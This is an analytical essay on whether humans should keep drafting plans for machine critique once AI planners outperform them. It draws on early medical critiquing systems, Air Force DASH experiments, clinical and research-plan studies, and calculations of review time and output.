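# Should humans keep drafting the plans once AI planners outperform them?

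## What does it mean for humans to propose and machines to critique?

In human drafting, a person writes a plan, an AI system criticises it, and the person revises it and decides whether to act on it. In AI drafting, the AI writes the plan, and a person reviews it and decides whether to act on it. A plan is a set of steps meant to reach a goal, written before anyone acts on it. The proposer writes a candidate plan for others to judge, and the critic examines someone else's plan and reports its faults, risks or alternatives.

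In the early 1980s, medical researchers developed the practice of having humans draft plans and machines critique them. At the time, planning software generally had less knowledge than the physicians who used it. AI planners that write better plans than people do, and write them faster, would remove part of the original case for this practice, though how much depends on what that case was.

### Four roles

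Planned work involves four roles: setting the goal, proposing a plan, judging the plan, and carrying it out. People often don't distinguish between them. For example, "letting the AI decide" can mean that an AI wrote a plan and a person approved it, that the AI also approved the plan, or that it simply acted.

When a person drafts the plan, an AI looks for faults in it, whereas when an AI drafts the plan, a person has to find the faults unless someone adds a second AI as critic. In both arrangements a person sets the goal and makes the final decision, and either a person or a machine can carry out the plan.

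### One patient, planned twice

Perry Miller, an anaesthesiologist at Yale, built ATTENDING, the program that gave the first worked example of human drafting. He presented it to his profession in *Critiquing Anesthetic Management* (Miller, 1983). Rennels and Miller (1988) describe a case in *Artificial intelligence research in anesthesia and intensive care*. A man with a history of severe asthma needs an operation, and his blood volume may be low. The anaesthetist picks the details of the patient and operation from menus, then enters her own plan: medication beforehand, induction (putting the patient to sleep), intubation (placing a breathing tube) and maintenance of the anaesthetic. For induction she chooses thiopental, a fast-acting barbiturate.

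ATTENDING returns a paragraph in English. It lists two risks of thiopental in this patient: bronchospasm (a tightening of the airways) because he has asthma, and a fall in blood pressure because his blood volume is low. It then describes ketamine as an alternative that supports blood pressure and widens the airways. The anaesthetist decides whether to keep thiopental or switch.

The program does this with a set of networks. Each link in a network stands for an action, such as rapid-sequence intubation or the use of a particular gas, and has a list of that action's risks. A path through the networks is a complete anaesthetic plan. The program traces the anaesthetist's path and searches for alternatives with fewer risks. It compares the risks roughly, then refines the comparison with rules about context. Finally, it assembles its paragraph from stored words and sentence fragments.

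Now suppose an AI drafts the plan for the same man. The anaesthetist enters only the patient and the operation, and the AI returns a complete plan, with ketamine for induction and a line explaining why. She reads it, perhaps changes something, and approves it. The patient may well get ketamine both times, but the anaesthetist has done different work. When she drafted the plan herself, she chose a drug before seeing the machine's output, and she read that output as an objection to her choice. With the AI drafting, she may never consider thiopental. If ketamine is wrong for this man because of something the menus had no entry for, she has to notice that while reading a plan that looks finished.

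Anaesthetists in the 1980s did not fully have that second option. The closest thing Rennels and Miller describe is a program by Harrison and Johnson that used about a thousand if-then rules to turn clinical details into recommendations. Most of the rules tied one feature of the patient to one piece of advice, such as "avoid vasopressors" (drugs that raise blood pressure). The program produced a list of reminders rather than a plan, and the user had to reconcile any that conflicted.

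### The original case for critiquing

Miller (1983), in *Medical Plan-Analysis*, claimed "social, medical, and medicolegal advantages" for ATTENDING over systems that in effect tell a physician how to practise medicine. Gertner (1996), in *Critiquing*, a dissertation on decision support for trauma surgeons, explains Miller's motives more fully. Medicine often has no single correct procedure, and a physician's choice may rest on her own experience or on nuances in the patient that programmers struggle to encode. When a program prescribes the right answer, some doctors will take it too literally, without weighing it, and others will keep disagreeing until they stop using the program. A physician who writes her own plan is plainly responsible for the result, and the legal worry was presumably that responsibility is less clear when a program issues instructions.

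ONCOCIN, a program that recommended cancer treatments according to established protocols, required physicians to justify every override. After physicians complained, its developers converted it into a critic. It still worked out its own treatment plan, but it waited for the physician to enter hers and then explained the significant differences between the two.

Researchers in other fields gave further reasons for using machines as critics, which Irandoust (2006) reduces to two in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, a survey for Canada's defence research agency. Critics suit fields where nobody can write down all the relevant knowledge, and users who do not want to cede the decision. Much of the support for both reasons comes from Gerhard Fischer and colleagues, computer scientists who built critics for design work. In one study that Irandoust cites, their system HYDRA, with only 24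 rules, helped both amateur and expert kitchen designers. Those rules could flag a badly placed stove even though they could not design a kitchen. Fischer's group also argued that automation can turn people into "button-pushers", whereas a critic forces them to take responsibility for the product.

However, the argument from incomplete knowledge fits only what Irandoust calls analytical critics, which check a plan against rules and constraints. Comparative critics generate their own solution and report where the user's differs, so they are already planners. Irandoust classes ATTENDING, the first critiquing system, as comparative, which means it had some means of drafting and Miller chose not to use it that way. Hagglund (1993) goes further in *Introducing expert critiquing systems* and holds that a critic is typically harder to build than a conventional advice-giver, because it needs enough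 knowledge to comment on many approaches besides its preferred one.

### Which reasons need the machine to be weaker?

Some of these reasons depend on the machine being the worse planner, and others would hold against a better one.

| Reason for human drafting | Who gives it | Does it need a weaker machine? |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's knowledge of the field has gaps | Irandoust | Yes |
| A partial critic can be useful while its builders work towards a full planner | Hagglund | Yes |
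| A few comments take less attention than a whole plan | Gertner | No, but the human draft must be mostly sound |
| Users resist giving up decisions | Irandoust; Hagglund | No |
| The user has to answer for the result | Irandoust | No |
| Competent practitioners legitimately differ | Gertner; Hagglund | No |
| The user's goals may differ from the machine's settings | Rennels and Miller | No |

Hagglund accepts that the stepping-stone argument stops applying once the knowledge base is complete enough, because the same software can then solve problems in the style of a traditional expert system. The argument from gaps can still hold after a planner outperforms people on ordinary cases, because the planner can still be brittle, meaning that it tends to fail in situations its designers did not foresee.

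TraumAID, developed at the University of Pennsylvania, planned the first hours of hospital care for people with gunshot and stab wounds. Three experienced trauma surgeons compared its plans with the care that patients had received, without knowing which was which, and preferred TraumAID's plans by a statistically significant margin. Gertner nonetheless turned the system into a critic, TraumaTIQ, which reads the physician's orders as staff enter them and comments only where a departure from TraumAID's plan might matter.

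Gertner's reasons for having the machine critique had more to do with physicians' attention than with the quality of the plans. Physicians who tried an early version in an emergency room objected to reading a whole plan, because much of it matched what they already intended and they could not easily find the parts that would have improved their own. Critiquing saves attention only while the human draft is nearly right, since that keeps the comments short. If the machine becomes a much better planner, its critique of an ordinary human plan comes close to a rewrite, and the physician ends up reading the whole machine plan after drafting her own. Gertner also concedes that critiquing may be the wrong approach for novices when the aim is to get the task done, since direct suggestions would serve them better. The same reasoning starts to apply to an experienced surgeon when a program plans better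 than she does.

User resistance is the weakest of the remaining reasons, because it may change with habit and gives people who are content with AI drafting no reason to refuse it. Responsibility is a stronger reason. Irandoust argues that people who must answer for a decision will not accept a solution they took no part in working out. She also cites a paradox in ordinary advice-giving systems, whose users must monitor and sometimes overrule a machine presumed to be more competent than they are. That becomes harder as the machine improves. But people can take part without writing the first draft. An anaesthetist who studies an AI's plan until she could defend it at an inquiry has also taken part. The argument then depends on her review time, which is the time a person needs to judge a plan well enough to answer for it.

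Practitioners legitimately work in different ways, so a human's plan can differ from the machine's and be just as good. Human drafting leaves room for such plans, but a capable planner could also accommodate them by offering several options, so this reason supports human choice more clearly than human drafting. Even when humans draft, they may not keep these differences, because comparative critics can lead users to make their work more like the machine's, as Irandoust notes.

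Goals are harder to hand over, because people do not always know them in enough detail to state them before they plan. VQ-ATTENDING, a later program of Miller's for patients on ventilators, shows the difficulty on a small scale. In one case a patient has dangerously low blood oxygen and raised pressure inside the skull. The physician proposes to leave the oxygen concentration at 60 per cent and to raise slightly the pressure that the ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths. VQ-ATTENDING infers that adequate oxygen in the blood is the main goal and that avoiding oxygen toxicity and high airway pressure comes second. On that basis it proposes trying pure oxygen first, since more airway pressure could make the pressure in the skull worse. This proposal depends on a ranking that the program supplied. Rennels and Miller ask what such a system should do when the physician ranks the goals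 differently, and suggest that it might criticise her goals as well as her tactics. People have to settle such trade-offs when they draft a plan themselves, but may not notice them in a plan they receive.

### What "outperform" covers

A claim that AI planners outperform human ones can refer to five different things.

- Average quality is how good the plans are over many ordinary cases. One measure is the share of usable plans, meaning plans that qualified judges would accept for execution.
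- The worst case is how bad the worst plans are. An anaesthetic planner that improves slightly on most patients and kills one whom a human would have saved may lead on average and still be unacceptable.
- Speed runs from the request to a plan that someone can act on, so it includes data entry and review time. Physicians using the early TraumAID had to leave the bedside to type.
- Cost includes the wages of everyone who drafts, checks or corrects, as well as the price of the computing.
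- Performance in unfamiliar situations is where brittleness shows. TraumAID's knowledge covered only penetrating injuries to the chest and abdomen, so its win over the surgeons' actual care implied nothing about the victim of a car crash.

The surgeons' blind comparison measured the average quality of plans on paper, and even that measure is less reliable than it sounds because experts disagree about what counts as a fault. Gertner found that most of the errors the surgeons marked were each marked by only one of them, though nobody had asked them to mark every error. In a separate test on 97 actual treatment plans, TraumaTIQ produced about 70 per cent of the comments that at least two of three experts made, and 48 per cent of those that only one made.

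AI planners can outperform humans in different ways, which affect different arguments for human drafting. If an AI is better on average quality and speed, the argument that humans should draft because AI planners have gaps still holds. Only better performance in the worst case and in unfamiliar situations would remove it. No performance lead directly weakens the arguments from responsibility or from the user's goals, although a large enough lead means giving up more performance to act on them.

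Some designs for advanced AI, called open agency architectures, give planning, judging and acting to separate systems instead of a single agent. Their designers therefore also have to decide whether a person, one AI or several competing AIs should propose the plans.

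## Where do AI planners already outperform human planners?

Researchers and military staff have compared AI plans with human ones in at least three fields: battle management, medicine and scientific research. In the military tests, the AI planners were far faster than people and produced many more options. Results on quality were less consistent. One military tool wrote valid plans about twice as often as people did, but doctors rated an AI's treatment plans as less practical than their colleagues' plans. Nearly all the judges rated plans without seeing them carried out. In the one study where people carried out plans from both sources, the AI plans were rated higher beforehand but no longer had higher ratings afterward.

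### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software companies and a military coding team had a week or two to build planning tools. The Air Force then tested the tools against battle managers, the military staff who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, on simulated combat problems. The Air Force scored the answers itself, and nobody flew any of the plans.

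DASH-1, in the spring, covered the early planning step of deciding which actions towards a target or other object, from attack to rescue, are possible, permissible and desirable. US and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then similar ones with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official release, reports that average decision time fell seven-fold with the software. The software also generated three times as many valid solutions, and its errors were "on par with human error". Practice may explain part of the gain, since the unaided round came first.

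In July, DASH-2 tested AI tools on choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a given target. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's official account, reports that the tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams, with accuracy "on par with human performance". In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

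A few days after that release, Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team that ran the experiment, gave reporters a less flattering account. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports him saying that human staff produced three courses of action, the military term for candidate plans, in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. That works out to 400 times the human rate, but he said not all ten were viable. The faults were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of a plan that relied on a weapon with an infrared sensor and ignored the cloudy weather. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks, and expected later versions to do better.

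The two accounts can both be true. If 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations are valid, "on par with human performance" may mean that people made about as many mistakes. Henley gives no human accuracy figure for DASH-2 that would settle this. The general's admission is more credible because he was promoting the same programme, and it matters more to a commander than the claim of parity. Two of the companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or some 300 per problem, and somebody who knows how infrared sensors behave in cloud has to find the bad ones.

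In DASH-3, held in September, AI tools and human planners from the US, Canada and the UK produced whole courses of action, including supporting aircraft, fuel, timing and routes. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy vessel adrift at sea. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people typically took around 19 minutes to produce a course of action, and 48 per cent of their options counted as viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met the same standard.

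### How much of the DASH-3 gap is real?

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the experiments, gave most of the caveats himself in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space, cyber operations and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

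Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The human planners then had one hour to solve the problems, and the organisers deliberately put them under pressure. Many forgot or misremembered what they had read. They also worked with unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they normally use. The 48 per cent figure therefore comes from people working outside their speciality, in a hurry, with unfamiliar equipment. Experienced joint planners might do much better on their own systems.

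The 97 per cent has the opposite bias. It belongs to a single tool, the best of about half a dozen, whose developers had normalised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The "under a minute" excludes the hours they spent on this. Henley compares this tool's score with a figure for human plans in general, and reports neither the tools' average score nor the best human team's. Picking the highest of several scores afterwards also overstates how good that tool is, because some of its lead will be luck.

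The simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff manually announced effects such as airfield closures. Since the general's example of a faulty plan in DASH-2 was about weather, DASH-3 was a poor test of whether the developers had fixed that kind of fault. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the AI outputs as "about 80% solutions" that made a good foundation.

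The DASH-3 result is still useful evidence, because military staff do meet unfamiliar problems under time pressure, and software that retains every line of a briefing has an advantage there. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, conceded in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that the tools were "not perfect", but said that operators thought them better than their current methods. DASH-3 supports the claim that a well-prepared tool can beat hurried staff outside their speciality, but we cannot infer from it how the same tool would compare with a good planning team on problems that the team knows.

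### Treatment plans in medicine

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested Google's AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text, at a primary care clinic in Boston. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE then wrote a management plan covering tests, treatment and follow-up, which the researchers stored without showing it to the patient or the clinician. The clinicians (attending physicians, residents and nurse practitioners) saw the patients as usual, and the researchers took the clinicians' plans from the medical charts.

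For each of 98 patients, three internal medicine physicians rated an AI plan and a clinician's plan without knowing which was which, after software had put both into the same format. They guessed the source correctly 59 per cent of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. Their ratings for appropriateness and safety did not differ significantly between the two, but they rated the clinicians' plans significantly higher for practicality and cost-effectiveness.

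The clinicians had more information than AMIE, which had only the text chat. They could question patients again and examine those who came in person. They also received the transcript of AMIE's conversation, including its list of possible diagnoses, so AMIE may have influenced some of their plans. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5, a family of models from 2025, and a newer model might do better.

AI planners score higher when judges measure plans against written guidelines. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), an earlier study of AMIE, compared it with 21 primary care physicians on 100 simulated cases, each spread over several visits, with actors as patients. Specialist physicians and the actors rated their performance. AMIE was no worse than the primary care physicians overall, its treatments and investigations were more precise, and its plans followed clinical guidelines more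 closely. The researchers had built the cases around such guidelines, and AMIE could consult guidelines as it planned.

The widest apparent gap between AI and human planners comes from *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), a study that was not designed as a contest. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 written cases. An AI grader that the researchers had calibrated against physicians' ratings then compared each plan with the recommendations in a clinical reference work. The physicians' unaided plans met the standard in 50.5 per cent of cases. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which used web search and merged several drafts into one, met it in 84.6 per cent.

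Those two numbers are not directly comparable, because the AI's score comes from a separate set of 3,200 cases. Bergamaschi and colleagues state that their physician study does not test whether AI outperforms doctors. More than half of the physicians' 200 cases involved hospital or specialist care outside a primary care physician's routine work. The physicians met the standard in about 61 per cent of the ordinary clinic cases and 30 per cent of the specialist ones. The grading also penalised omissions more than unnecessary tests, which favours a planner that can list every test freely. Physicians have to ration tests and referrals, and often spread them over several visits. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite other research in which language models recommended broader testing and more referrals than the treating physicians, at a higher projected cost.

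This may explain why the medical results seem to disagree. A long, thorough plan scores well against a checklist but poorly on practicality and cost. AI planners are probably better than many primary care physicians at recalling everything a guideline recommends, but worse at deciding which recommendations are worth following for a particular patient.

### Research plans before and after execution

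A research plan sets out a question, a method, and experiments that could show whether the method works. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, ran the most informative comparison in any of the three fields, because they had people carry out the plans. In an earlier study, experts had rated research ideas in natural language processing without knowing whether other experts or an AI system had written them. Si and colleagues randomly assigned 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas to 43 researchers, who could refine experimental details, such as the choice of dataset, but not change the core method. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. A new panel of 58 expert reviewers then rated the finished work, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

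| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. After execution, they scored lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, these differences were not statistically significant. The AI ideas' scores did fall significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. On effectiveness, they fell by almost two points, while the human ideas' scores hardly changed.

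Poor execution does not seem to be the cause. People spent less time carrying out AI ideas than human ones, an average of 94 hours against 113, but reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and nearly the same for faithfulness to the original idea. Si and colleagues found instead that reviewers considered more factors once they could see results, and noticed weaknesses that earlier reviewers had missed.

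The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model far behind current ones, so the drop might not be as large today. The problem with rating ideas on paper is harder to dismiss. Scores before execution mostly predicted scores afterwards only weakly, and AI proposals rated more exciting tended to become projects rated less exciting. The judges in DASH-3 and the medical studies were also rating plans that nobody had carried out, or whose results they had not seen.

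AI companies say that newer systems now do a substantial part of their research. In September 2026 Anthropic stated, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings. In the same month OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that over half of the successful four- to eight-hour agent tasks still needed human intervention.

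All of these figures are self-reported, and none compares an AI's plan with a human's plan for the same project. A company might let an AI lead a quarter of its research because the AI is cheaper or always available, even if its plans are no better. People have also already done some of the planning for a well-defined task, since someone had to decide that it was worth doing and what would count as finishing it.

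### Where the evidence is strong, mixed and thin

There is strong evidence that AI planners work faster and generate more options than human planners. All three DASH experiments found advantages on both measures that were too large for flaws in the experiments' design to explain. The largest speed figures, such as the 400-fold gain, cover only the time a tool needs to generate plans. Measurements that include the people using the tools show smaller but still large gains, such as the seven-fold gain in DASH-1. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that, in a follow-up experiment in May 2026, one officer estimated his team could finish five or six taskings in the time one had taken before.

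The evidence on average plan quality is mixed. AI planners lead on tactical validity in DASH-3 and on adherence to medical guidelines. Physicians lead on practicality and cost, and the Boston study found no clear difference in appropriateness or safety. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical consultations, many AI systems working alone outscored physicians who had AI assistance. More recent military experiments have not settled the question. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes findings on operators' workload and on how well the tools fit together, but gives no new scores comparing human and machine plans.

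There is little evidence on how often AI planners make severe errors, and some of it is worrying. The 24 AI systems in *First, do NOHARM* gave advice that could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6 per cent of cases, and more than four-fifths of the severe errors were omissions. Bergamaschi and colleagues report a much lower rate of major errors, under 1 per cent for the AI models and 2 per cent for the unaided physicians, again on different sets of cases. But the physicians who helped calibrate their grader found only one major error among the 200 AI plans they rated, so the grader has had little testing on dangerous plans. Small studies cannot rule out rare fatal errors. If a planner made none in 98 patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent (the upper end of the usual 95 per cent confidence range).

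Unfamiliar situations have had even less testing. The problems in DASH-3 were new to the human planners, but the developers of the winning tool had the briefing in advance and reworked it for their software, so the test doesn't show how the tool would handle a problem they hadn't prepared for. Bergamaschi and colleagues partly tested brittleness, but did not compare the models with humans. AI models scored about 11 percentage points lower on cases that called for international guidance than on matching US cases, sometimes using British terms while applying American treatment criteria. They also often gave outdated advice when a guideline had recently changed.

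Evidence on how plans turn out once they are carried out is the scarcest of all, and it shows no clear lead for AI planners. Besides the research projects, there is a trial in primary care clinics, cited by Bergamaschi and colleagues, in which AI support improved treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failures within 14 days. Isolated successes, such as the Mars rover drives planned by AI, show that AI plans can work in practice. To show that they work better than human plans, someone would have to carry out both kinds under the same conditions and compare them.

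## What does it cost to require a human draft?

Requiring people to write the first draft takes time, and it can also lower the quality of the plans once the AI is the better planner. In one simple calculation, AI drafting yields about four times as many usable plans per hour, but the lead disappears if a person needs about 25 minutes to review each AI plan. In another, a person would have to write about 27 drafts, which would take more than eight hours, to match an AI whose average plan is two standard deviations better. Both calculations rest on assumptions, and the second result changes a great deal when they are relaxed.

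### Usable plans per hour

The speed of either arrangement depends on how many minutes each plan takes and what share of the plans are usable:

Usable plans per hour = 60 × usable share ÷ minutes per plan

The minutes include both the person's time and the machine's, assuming the person waits while the machine works. The example below uses Henley's figures for DASH-3 where possible and assumes the rest. Henley's figures make the AI look better than it is.

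| | Human drafting | AI drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the draft | 19 minutes (DASH-3) | 1 minute (DASH-3, rounded up) |
| Revision or review | 5 minutes of revision (assumed) | 5 minutes of review (assumed) |
| Usable share | 90% after critique (assumed) | 97% (DASH-3's best tool) |
| Usable plans per hour | 2.25 | 9.7 |

The assumption that 90 per cent of human plans are usable favours human drafting, since only 48 per cent of the human options in DASH-3 were viable without a critic. But the gap in output depends more on the time each plan takes than on the share that is usable. Even if critique made every human plan usable, the human rate would rise only to 2.5 usable plans an hour, while the AI would still produce 7 if its usable share fell to 70 per cent, the figure for one DASH-2 tool.

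Review time matters much more. If each review takes about 25 minutes, roughly as long as a person needs to write and revise a plan from scratch, AI drafting slows to 2.25 usable plans an hour. AI drafting is therefore faster only if people can review a plan more quickly than they can write one. Major General Robert Claude, who described the DASH-2 results to reporters, expected people to keep checking the viability of AI plans "for the foreseeable future" (Breaking Defense, 2025).

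The example also assumes that stating the problem to the AI takes the planner no time. If she needs ten minutes to set out the goal and the constraints, AI drafting falls to 3.6 plans an hour. Someone who drafts her own plan can work out her goals as she writes.

However, the 25-minute threshold assumes that the AI's critique is short. If the critique amounts to a rewrite, the planner has to write her own draft and also review the AI's. AI drafting is then faster however long the review takes, unless writing her own draft saves her at least as much review time as the draft took to write. It might save some, because she would already know the problem.

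### Review as the limit on speed

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, provides measurements that fit this calculation, though its tasks produce many kinds of documents, spreadsheets and designs, most of which are not plans in the strict sense. On 220 tasks, experienced professionals reported needing an average of 404 minutes to do the work, and graders took an average of 109 minutes to assess an AI's version. Review therefore took 27 per cent as long as doing the work, close to the ratio of 5 minutes to 19 in the example.

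GPT-5, a model from August 2025, produced its versions 90 times faster than the professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that this speed-up would shrink to 1.12 times if an expert reviewed each version and redid the work whenever it was not better than a human's. It would be 1.39 times if the expert instead kept asking for new versions until one was good enough.

An AI's version can fail that test and still be usable. When other experts rated the versions that had lost to a human's, they judged only about 29 per cent bad or catastrophic, and the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". If the expert redid only the bad and catastrophic ones, the speed-up would be about 2.2 times. Even a perfect AI that answered instantly could not exceed 3.7 times, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking work that takes 404 minutes to do. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo,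 2026), a study of how to measure the time AI saves, puts the ceiling at 3.6 with GPT-5's drafting time included. A newer model would need fewer redos, but it could not raise the ceiling much unless its work was also quicker to check.

These review times are approximate. The graders were ranking pieces of work against each other, which may take longer than reading one. But they did not have to answer for the result, and a reviewer who does may take longer still. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes and the time supervisors spend reviewing human work.

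In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect review to become the main limit on the whole economy. In their model, computing power keeps lowering the cost of getting an AI to do a task, while human attention and experience limit how cheaply anyone can check the result. Review is also the limit in the example. Even with an instant, flawless planner, a five-minute review allows 12 plans an hour, and only a shorter review can raise that rate.

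Planners under pressure can shorten the review by checking less. To judge whether this saves time overall, Lijo uses the break-even defect cost, which is the time saved per task divided by the extra faults per task. In the example, AI drafting saves 18 minutes per plan. If a hurried review let through three more faulty plans per hundred than human drafting did, AI drafting would still save time as long as each faulty plan took less than 600 minutes (ten hours) to put right. A faulty staff rota may meet that condition, but a faulty airstrike plan is very unlikely to.

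Lijo also models how long a careful reviewer should check. The longer she looks, the less likely she is to miss a fault, but each extra minute helps less. Suppose a fault takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix, and ten hours to deal with if she misses it. If 3 per cent of the AI's plans are faulty, she should spend about 6 minutes checking each one, and if 30 per cent are faulty, about 18. Six minutes is close to the assumed five, but 18 would use up most of the gain from AI drafting.

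The best checking time also rises with the stakes. For the 3 per cent planner, it passes 25 minutes if a missed fault would waste more than about 400 hours. People would have to check human plans for longer too, so this does not by itself make human drafting faster. But if high-stakes plans are finished five or ten times faster, we should suspect that someone has stopped checking. Lijo found a similar drop in checking in a small experiment, although the reviewer was an AI. When he told the reviewer that the drafter made a tenth of its actual number of errors, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and wrong figures got through in 22.5 per cent of briefs instead of none.

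### Waiting for the first plan

Requiring a human draft reduces the number of plans produced per hour and delays the first plan. An organisation can make up for the lower rate by adding people. In the example, five planners drafting by hand would together produce more usable plans per hour than one planner with an AI, but their first plan would still take 24 minutes, compared with six with the AI. When a ship is drifting towards rocks, extra planners do not help much unless they can divide a single plan between them.

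Review can reduce the time that AI drafting saves. An AI may produce ten plans within a minute, but a single reviewer who spends five minutes on each needs 50 minutes to check them all. She could act on the first good one, but then she would have no use for the other nine.

For many tasks neither cost matters, such as an operation scheduled for next month, a building that will take two years to construct, or an annual budget. Si and colleagues recruited researchers who spent about 100 hours carrying out each research idea, so an extra 18 minutes of planning would have added 0.3 per cent to the work. In these cases people have time to write the plan themselves, and the argument against requiring them to do so has to rest on the quality of the plan.

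### How many human drafts match one AI plan?

People could compete with a better AI planner by writing several independent drafts and having a critic pick the best, since even an average planner occasionally writes an excellent plan. We assume for now that the critic never errs and takes no time, and that the quality of human drafts follows a normal distribution, whose standard deviation measures how widely the drafts vary. About one draft in 44 is then at least two standard deviations better than average, and about one in 740 is at least three.

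| Independent human drafts | Expected quality of the best, in standard deviations above the human average | Writing time at 19 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 hours |
| 27 | 2.00 | 8.6 hours |
| 30 | 2.04 | 9.5 hours |
| 100 | 2.51 | 32 hours |
| 450 | 3.00 | 143 hours |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 317 hours |

Picking the best of ten drafts gains a standard deviation and a half over the average draft. Going from 100 drafts to 1,000 gains less than half as much and takes 285 more hours of work. So if the AI's average plan is two standard deviations better than the average human plan, people can match it with a long day's drafting. If the gap is three, they need three or four working weeks. A large enough staff could avoid the wait by writing all the drafts at once, but they would still have to be paid for those hours.

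A gap of two standard deviations is plausible. If human and AI plans in DASH-3 varied equally widely, usable shares of 48 per cent for humans and 97 per cent for the best tool would put the tool about 1.9 standard deviations ahead, which is worth about 23 human drafts. The true gap is probably smaller, given how much the conditions favoured that tool.

People who only need a usable plan need far fewer drafts. If 48 per cent of human drafts are usable and a perfect critic can recognise them, a planner who keeps writing until one passes will need about two drafts on average, or 40 minutes. The much larger numbers of drafts apply when a better plan is worth a lot more than an adequate one, as it might be in treating a dangerous illness, and would matter little for a delivery schedule that either works or does not.

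The comparison so far also limits the AI to one plan. Suppose it instead writes ten for the same critic to choose from. If its plans vary as widely and as independently as human ones, the best will be about 3.5 standard deviations above the human average. People would need nearly 3,000 drafts to match that. Plans from the same AI may well resemble each other, which would make this advantage smaller.

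### Relaxing the assumptions

Human drafting benefits most when critics improve drafts as well as choose among them, because improving a draft takes much less time than writing many more in the hope of a good one. Suppose a round of critique and five minutes of revision make every draft one standard deviation better. To match an AI that is two standard deviations ahead, people then need about four drafts instead of 27, or 96 minutes of work including revision. If the AI is three ahead, they need 27 instead of 450. If later rounds helped as much as the first, two or three rounds would bring a single average draft up to the AI's level, although by then much of the plan may have come from the critic.

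Human drafts also resemble one another, because planners share training, briefings and habits. If the quality of any two drafts is correlated at 0.5, the expected gain from choosing the best shrinks by about 30 per cent. An expected gain of two standard deviations then takes about 260 drafts, or 82 hours. An organisation that wants variety would do better to ask people with different backgrounds than to ask the same team again.

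Choosing the best draft also ignores what people can do together. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, gives an example in which coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers score the reverse. The job needs both skills, and weakness in either holds it back, so the formula for overall competence gives each person 1.8 when working alone. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers scores 5. An AI that scored 3 on both skills would therefore beat each person alone but lose to the team. The scores are invented, and Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts. But the example shows a flaw in the table above, which assumes that the best human plan must come from one person's draft. A surgeon and an anaesthetist planning together may produce a plan that neither would write alone, even after many drafts.

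Critics' mistakes do the most harm to the strategy of writing many drafts. If a critic's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with true quality, people need about 100 drafts to gain two standard deviations. At 0.5 they need more than 18,000, which would take one person about three years of work. Real critics may not be much better than that. On GDPval tasks, expert graders agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time, and an AI grader agreed with them 66 per cent of the time. Evidence from research ideas gives even less reason for confidence, because reviewers' ratings before anyone had tried the ideas mostly predicted later ratings only weakly. Searching thousands of drafts for the one a flawed critic scores highest also creates safety problems.

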